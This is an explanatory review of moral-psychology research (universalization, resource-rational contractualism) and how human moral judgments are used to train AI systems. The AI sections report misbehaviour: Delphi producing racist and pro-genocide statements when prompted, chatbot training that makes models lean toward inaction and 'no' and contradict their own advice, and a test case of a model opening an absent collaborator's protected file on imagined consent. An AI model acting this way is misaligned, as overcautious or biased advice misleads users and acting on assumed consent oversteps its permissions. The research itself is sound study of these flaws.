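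### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) argue that people sometimes judge an act by universalization, which means imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The word "free" matters because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone felt free to become one.

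In their main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population will certainly collapse if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook. Participants learn how many others would like to use it, and that these others will not actually do so. The model gives the probability that someone will find John's choice acceptable:

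P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, U(n) is the total benefit if they all did, and U(0) is the total benefit if nobody did. τ sets how strongly the difference between these totals affects the judgment, and β represents a general tendency to find acts acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose τ is 1, and β and U(0) are 0. The probability is 88% if two people are interested and U(2) is 2, but 5% if ten are interested and U(10) is −3.

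Two other models make different predictions. Someone who considers only what will actually happen should always accept John's choice, because one hook harms nobody. Someone who expects everyone who wants to use the hook to do so should object most when one more person could determine whether the fish survive, and less when so many want it that the fish will die out anyway. Universalization fitted participants' judgments better than either model. Levine and colleagues also found signs of universalization in children.

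In another study, participants assessed possible reasons why various acts were wrong. They accepted the reason that the outcome would be bad if everyone did the same in 77% of responses about acts like overfishing, but also in 52% of responses about directly harmful acts such as hitting. People may therefore find this reason convincing even when they did not use it to reach their judgment. Levine and colleagues do not claim that universalization is the only or the main way people make moral judgments.

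### Morality as approximate agreement

Imagining that everyone felt free to do something is much like asking what everyone could agree to, as *Contractualist Moral Cognition* points out. In philosophy, contractualism bases right and wrong on what people would agree to. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) base a broader theory on agreement in *Resource-rational contractualism*. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time and mental effort. According to the theory, ideally everyone affected by a conflict of interests would negotiate a settlement, but this is seldom practical, so people use shortcuts. The theory describes how people judge, though Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also recommend it for AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*.

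The outcome people would agree to can differ from the one that produces the greatest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. A standard solution from the mathematician John Nash is to maximize the product of the two gains. If each person gets five tokens, they gain $5 and $10, and the product is 50. Any other division gives a smaller product.

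People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or relying on a past one. They can also make agreements that cover more than a single case. The table gives examples.

| What people agree on | Negotiating | Imagining a negotiation | Relying on the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Friends decide how to split a taxi fare | Would my coworker let me take her granola bar? | The professor didn't mind when I was late last time |
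| How much each person's interests count | An employee complains that her boss undervalues her | Would this make him feel that I don't care about him? | Our children's wishes count equally when we cut a cake |
| A rule for actions | Fishermen set limits on their catch | What if everyone felt free to use the new hook? | Good service deserves a 20% tip |

On this view, utilitarian thinking relies on earlier agreements about how much each person's interests count, and deontological thinking relies on agreed rules. Both approximate what people would agree to with little mental effort. This could explain why people care more about some people's welfare than others', and why they make exceptions to rules. For example, a customer who got the wrong coffee is allowed to go back to the front of the line, but one who is merely in a hurry is not.

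The theory predicts that people will put more effort into a judgment when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, tested this with a case that people could judge either by following a simple rule or by imagining what the two people involved would agree to (virtual bargaining). Only about a third of participants switched as the theory predicts, following the rule when the stakes were low and using virtual bargaining when they were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always bargained. This is good evidence that people use both methods.

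### Objections to the bargaining theory

Levine and colleagues accept that their theory does not explain everything. Parents feel strong duties to their babies, who have no bargaining power. People condemn taboo acts that affect nobody else's interests. Many people think it wrong to exploit a desperate worker, even if he agrees to terrible pay. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may have more equal rules in mind, of the kind a whole society would accept if nobody knew whether they would end up strong or weak.

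In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues underestimate rival theories and understate how many judgments their own theory cannot easily explain, including those about animals and people not yet born. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2026) revise the theory using the commentaries, which they say help to clarify its limitations.

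The commentaries also question whether the theory is falsifiable, and Footbridge shows why this is a serious worry. The man on the bridge would not agree to be pushed. But if all six people had negotiated before knowing who would be on the bridge, a rule allowing pushing would have given each of them a five in six chance of survival instead of one in six. The theory can therefore support either verdict unless its defenders specify in advance which negotiation people imagine.

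Other critics doubt that people choose between methods in the way the theory describes. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos argues that the mental effort available does not alone determine which method people use. This fits Trujillo and colleagues' finding that most participants kept to one method whatever the stakes. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman cite negotiation research showing how self-centered people can be. Someone who imagines a negotiation may therefore expect the other person to settle for too little.

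In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier question whether agreement has to be the goal. Rules could also be easily computed approximations of whatever produces the best consequences overall. To decide between these accounts, researchers need cases in which agreement and total benefit lead to different verdicts. Levine and colleagues describe one in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue while the neighbor cannot be contacted. Participants' judgments best fitted a model in which painting the house is acceptable if the neighbor gets a large enough share that he would have agreed. Models based on rules or total welfare fitted less well. This supports the bargaining theory for disputes over property and money, but it does not show that people judge killing or lying in the same way.

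## What follows for training AI on human moral judgments

AI developers train systems on people's moral judgments, and those systems then advise users or choose actions. A flaw in how developers collect the judgments can therefore lead to flawed advice or actions.

### How judgments enter training

Two of the main ways developers use human judgments are labeled verdicts and preference ratings. For labeled verdicts, people judge many acts and a system learns to predict their answers. For preference ratings, people compare two answers from a language model (a system trained to continue text) and pick the better one. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

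The remaining method uses written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Levine and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper on AI, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the revisions. People exercise their judgment in choosing and wording the principles.

Delphi, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, is the best-known system trained on labeled verdicts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that they trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans recruited online. On new examples, Delphi matched people's labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023. It also responded sensibly to context, calling it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill one to save a child, and wrong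 to kill one to please a child.

Visitors to Delphi's public website soon found worse answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist and pro-genocide statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the site within days.

Jiang and colleagues later tested whether Delphi would agree that 213 groups of people have each of 38 human rights. It disagreed in 1.3% of cases, most often about groups such as poor and homeless people. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have been accurate descriptions of how unfairly people are treated. A system trained to predict answers cannot learn whether its developers are asking how people are treated or how they should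 be treated unless the training data distinguish the two questions.

### Choosing the question and the people

Delphi, which labeled throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude", was trained on several kinds of judgment. Jiang and colleagues included manners on purpose, because some psychologists reject a sharp line between moral and conventional rules. But the kind of judgment matters for training, because an act's outcome affects how much people blame someone much more than how wrong they think the act was. A system trained on blame could therefore learn to judge decisions by how they happened to turn out. Developers who want a system to choose well should ask raters what someone ought to do before anyone knows the outcome.

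Delphi also shows the problem with relying on WEIRD raters. It classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though people there consider it unclean. More judgments from similar people would not fix this. Developers could recruit raters worldwide, but they would still have to decide whether to weight everyone's view equally or give more weight to the people affected, and a survey can't settle that.

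Giving raters more time may change their answers without improving them. For example, reflection did not reduce order effects in philosophers. Language models can also answer differently when they reason for longer. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers gave Switch and Footbridge to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and never approved of pushing the man. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, approved of pulling the lever in 99.2% and of pushing the man in 40.1%. The models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Longer reasoning also isn't enough to justify a developer's preference for o1-mini's answers.

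Developers may ask raters to explain their verdicts. People often misidentify what influenced them, and some keep a verdict even after abandoning every reason for it, so these explanations are weak evidence of what caused the verdict. The explanations may still contain good reasons, and a system can learn from them how to justify an answer. To find out what influences people's verdicts, developers have to vary one feature of a case at a time, as psychologists do.

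### What a majority label hides

Suppose a woman learns that her brother lied about his qualifications to get a job, and tells his employer. One hundred people read that she "reported her brother", and another hundred read that she "told the employer the truth". Both groups know all the facts.

| | "Reported her brother" | "Told the employer the truth" | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 55 | 70 | 125 |
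| Not acceptable | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Majority label | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If developers keep only the majority label, they lose the 15-point effect of the wording and the answers of the 75 people who objected. A system that always answers "acceptable" would score 100% against the labels but match only 62.5% of the individual answers. If approval had been 45% with one wording and 60% with the other, the same 15-point effect would have reversed the label. Majority labels therefore hide some wording effects and exaggerate others.

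Preference ratings can have a similar result. The usual reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores represents how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 55% of raters prefer an answer that approves of what the woman did, the reward model scores it 0.20 higher than one that condemns her. If 70% prefer it, the gap is 0.85. The scores reflect the size of the majority, but a language model trained to get the highest score will tend to give the approving answer nearly every time in both cases.

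Developers can avoid these losses by storing each person's answer with the wording that person saw. A system can then learn to predict 55% approval for one wording and 70% for the other. Averaging the two figures would give the wordings equal weight, but it would not show how people would answer a neutral wording. "Reported her brother" may remind people of a family duty that matters, or it may just sound unkind.

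### Exaggerated preferences and inconsistent answers

Some language models seem to have turned people's mild preferences into firm ones. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the self-driving car cases to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models generally favored humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they did so more uncompromisingly. In 2025, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the comparison to 52 models. Larger models came fairly close to human judgments, but updating a model did not reliably bring it closer.

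Training that rewards the majority's answer could make a model's choices more uncompromising than people's, though these comparisons do not show that such training was the cause. Some results may also depend on how the question is formatted. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers.

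Models can also have biases that are weaker or absent in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting might help more people, a tendency called omission bias. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

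404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", it has advised you both to stay and to leave.

The biases may come from chatbot training. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, but other models may differ. People giving preference ratings could easily miss such biases, because they cannot tell from one answer that the model would contradict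 it if asked differently.

People may also rate a model's advice highly whether or not it is sound. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, people rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. If developers train a model to earn high ratings, they cannot treat those ratings as independent evidence that its advice is good.

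Newer models still have biases of this kind, but the biases differ between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the act, but it may also favor the word "no" or the option printed last. Huang varied these influences separately. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mainly a bias toward the word "no" (−0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1). GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased in an ordinary test with reversed questions, but it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42), even when it answered with letters.

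Reasoning reduced some of these biases but didn't remove them all. Letting models write their decisions as free text worked better. A separate model classified these decisions, and the classifications agreed well with the original models' ratings on graded scales (median correlation 0.87).

### When agreement with people is misleading

A model should not change its verdict because of a label, but it may have good reason to when the facts change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Adding the benefits of breaking the rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it.

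In a survey of 132 people, close relationships had the largest effect on judgments (12 points) and benefits the smallest (8 points), but benefits had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people about the original cases did not necessarily react as people did when details of the cases changed. A test on fixed cases therefore poorly predicts how a model will respond to new details.

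Models can also match people's verdicts while attributing different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept silent. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they portrayed whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Such a model might misjudge someone who reports a colleague out of spite.

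Averaging can even make a model appear to have values that its individual answers do not support. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok choose the worse of two moral violations, in 12 sets of comparisons per model. A model that judges cruelty worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than disrespect, should also judge cruelty worse than disrespect.

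Even by a lenient standard, only 36 of the 60 sets fitted any such ranking. But averaged over all the sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people rank them. The researchers recorded each choice before the models could reason, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

### Inside the models and across languages

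In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral foundations inside 14 versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each foundation, they averaged a model's internal activity over texts about that foundation and subtracted the average for other texts. The resulting patterns helped distinguish Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. The patterns existed before chatbot training, which altered them. Strengthening a pattern shifted the model's moral answers in a predictable direction.

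Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that morality has several foundations rather than a single concern with harm. But they built the patterns from the theory's categories. A model may distinguish texts about purity from texts about loyalty even if the people who wrote them were worried about harm in both cases.

A model's verdict can also depend on the language of the case and the language it reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models cases in English or Chinese and separately told them which language to reason in. Across nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, changing the language of the written reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the case shifted them by 3.5. A developer who tests a model only in English would miss both effects.

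The cause of such differences is unclear. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposed that a language carries traces of how well institutions work where people speak it, so that bribery might seem more acceptable in some languages than in others. Six models judged cases in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. A study with explicit descriptions of institutions did not support the idea. In a follow-up, verdicts varied more between languages when the cases were ambiguous than when they had nothing to do with institutions. But the main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit cases, was not significant (p = 0.086).

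### Ways to use human judgments

Jiang and colleagues defend training AI on large numbers of human moral judgments. They argue that moral rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and that many examples can show how people handle these conflicts. They also argue that this method leaves less room for researchers' own values. Delphi's accuracy supports the first argument. The second is weaker, because researchers still choose the raters and the cases, and collecting more labels doesn't remove a prejudice the raters share.

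Developers can correct some known biases. Jiang and colleagues collected new judgments on questions that the public version of Delphi had got wrong. The improved system, Delphi+, made errors about human rights in 0.7% of cases, down from 1.3%. Developers can also vary wording and order and train a system to answer consistently. But consistency is not enough, since a system that approved of everything would be consistent. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, warn against assuming that a less biased model decides better. Developers also have to decide which influences are biases. Hardly anyone thinks the order of the options should affect a moral judgment, but people disagree about whether family ties should.

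A system could instead represent the spread of people's views. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Julia Haas and colleagues that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. If asked about the woman and her brother, such a system could explain that many people would object. This approach works well for advice, but it does not determine how a system should act when it has to. It also gives a prejudice more weight the more people share it.

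Written principles are easier to inspect than millions of labels, but a system still has to apply them. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, a list of 37 theories and approaches from philosophy and psychology. The models chose the relevant ones for each case and reasoned from them. Prompting alone raised one model's average score and lowered the scores of the other two. Training the models on their own reasoning from cases they had answered correctly raised all three scores, by 0.6 to 4.2 points out of 100. In many of the test cases, the right answer was whichever fitted a character's values, so the gains mostly show skill in applying values rather than choosing them.

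Levine and colleagues want AI systems, like people in their theory, to approximate what everyone affected would agree to. The attraction of this contractualist approach is that no group simply imposes its morality on the rest. A system would choose the method with the best expected result:

value of a method = product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

Suppose a system values a decision by multiplying two people's gains and subtracting the effort of reaching it. Following a rule gives gains of 2 and 3 and takes 1 unit of effort, for a value of 5. Simulating a negotiation takes 4 units but finds a solution with gains of 3 and 4, for a value of 8, so it is worth the effort. If the simulation only reached the same solution as the rule, its value would be 2, and the system should have followed the rule straight away.

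Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach him. Models told to follow rules did badly when breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to start by choosing a method fell in between. The researchers defined the correct answers by mutual benefit, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method but doesn't test whether the method is right.

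A system may also imagine consent that the collaborator would never give. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among their methods, and asking the collaborator is clearly safer when a mistake would be serious.

### Whether facts about judgment can settle how a machine should judge

All these proposals face the objection that no finding about how people judge can show how a machine should judge. Even if 90% of people approve of an act, it may still be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, makes the related point that a system gives a moral instruction when it answers "it's wrong", even if its developers only meant it to predict what people would say. Jiang and colleagues say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in their data, which is reasonable for researchers but does not help a user who wants to know what to do.

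The philosopher John Rawls offered a way to use people's judgments without treating them as final. In his method, reflective equilibrium, we revise our principles when they clash with firm judgments about cases, and revise our judgments when they clash with principles we have good reason to accept. Jiang and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Psychology can help by showing which judgments depend on things like the order of the options, but someone still has to decide whether to revise the judgment or the principle when the two conflict.

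People may also want machines to follow different standards than humans do. In some experiments, participants blamed robots and humans differently for the same choice, and many people object to machines making life-and-death decisions at all. Developers who ask raters only what a person should do assume that a machine should do the same.
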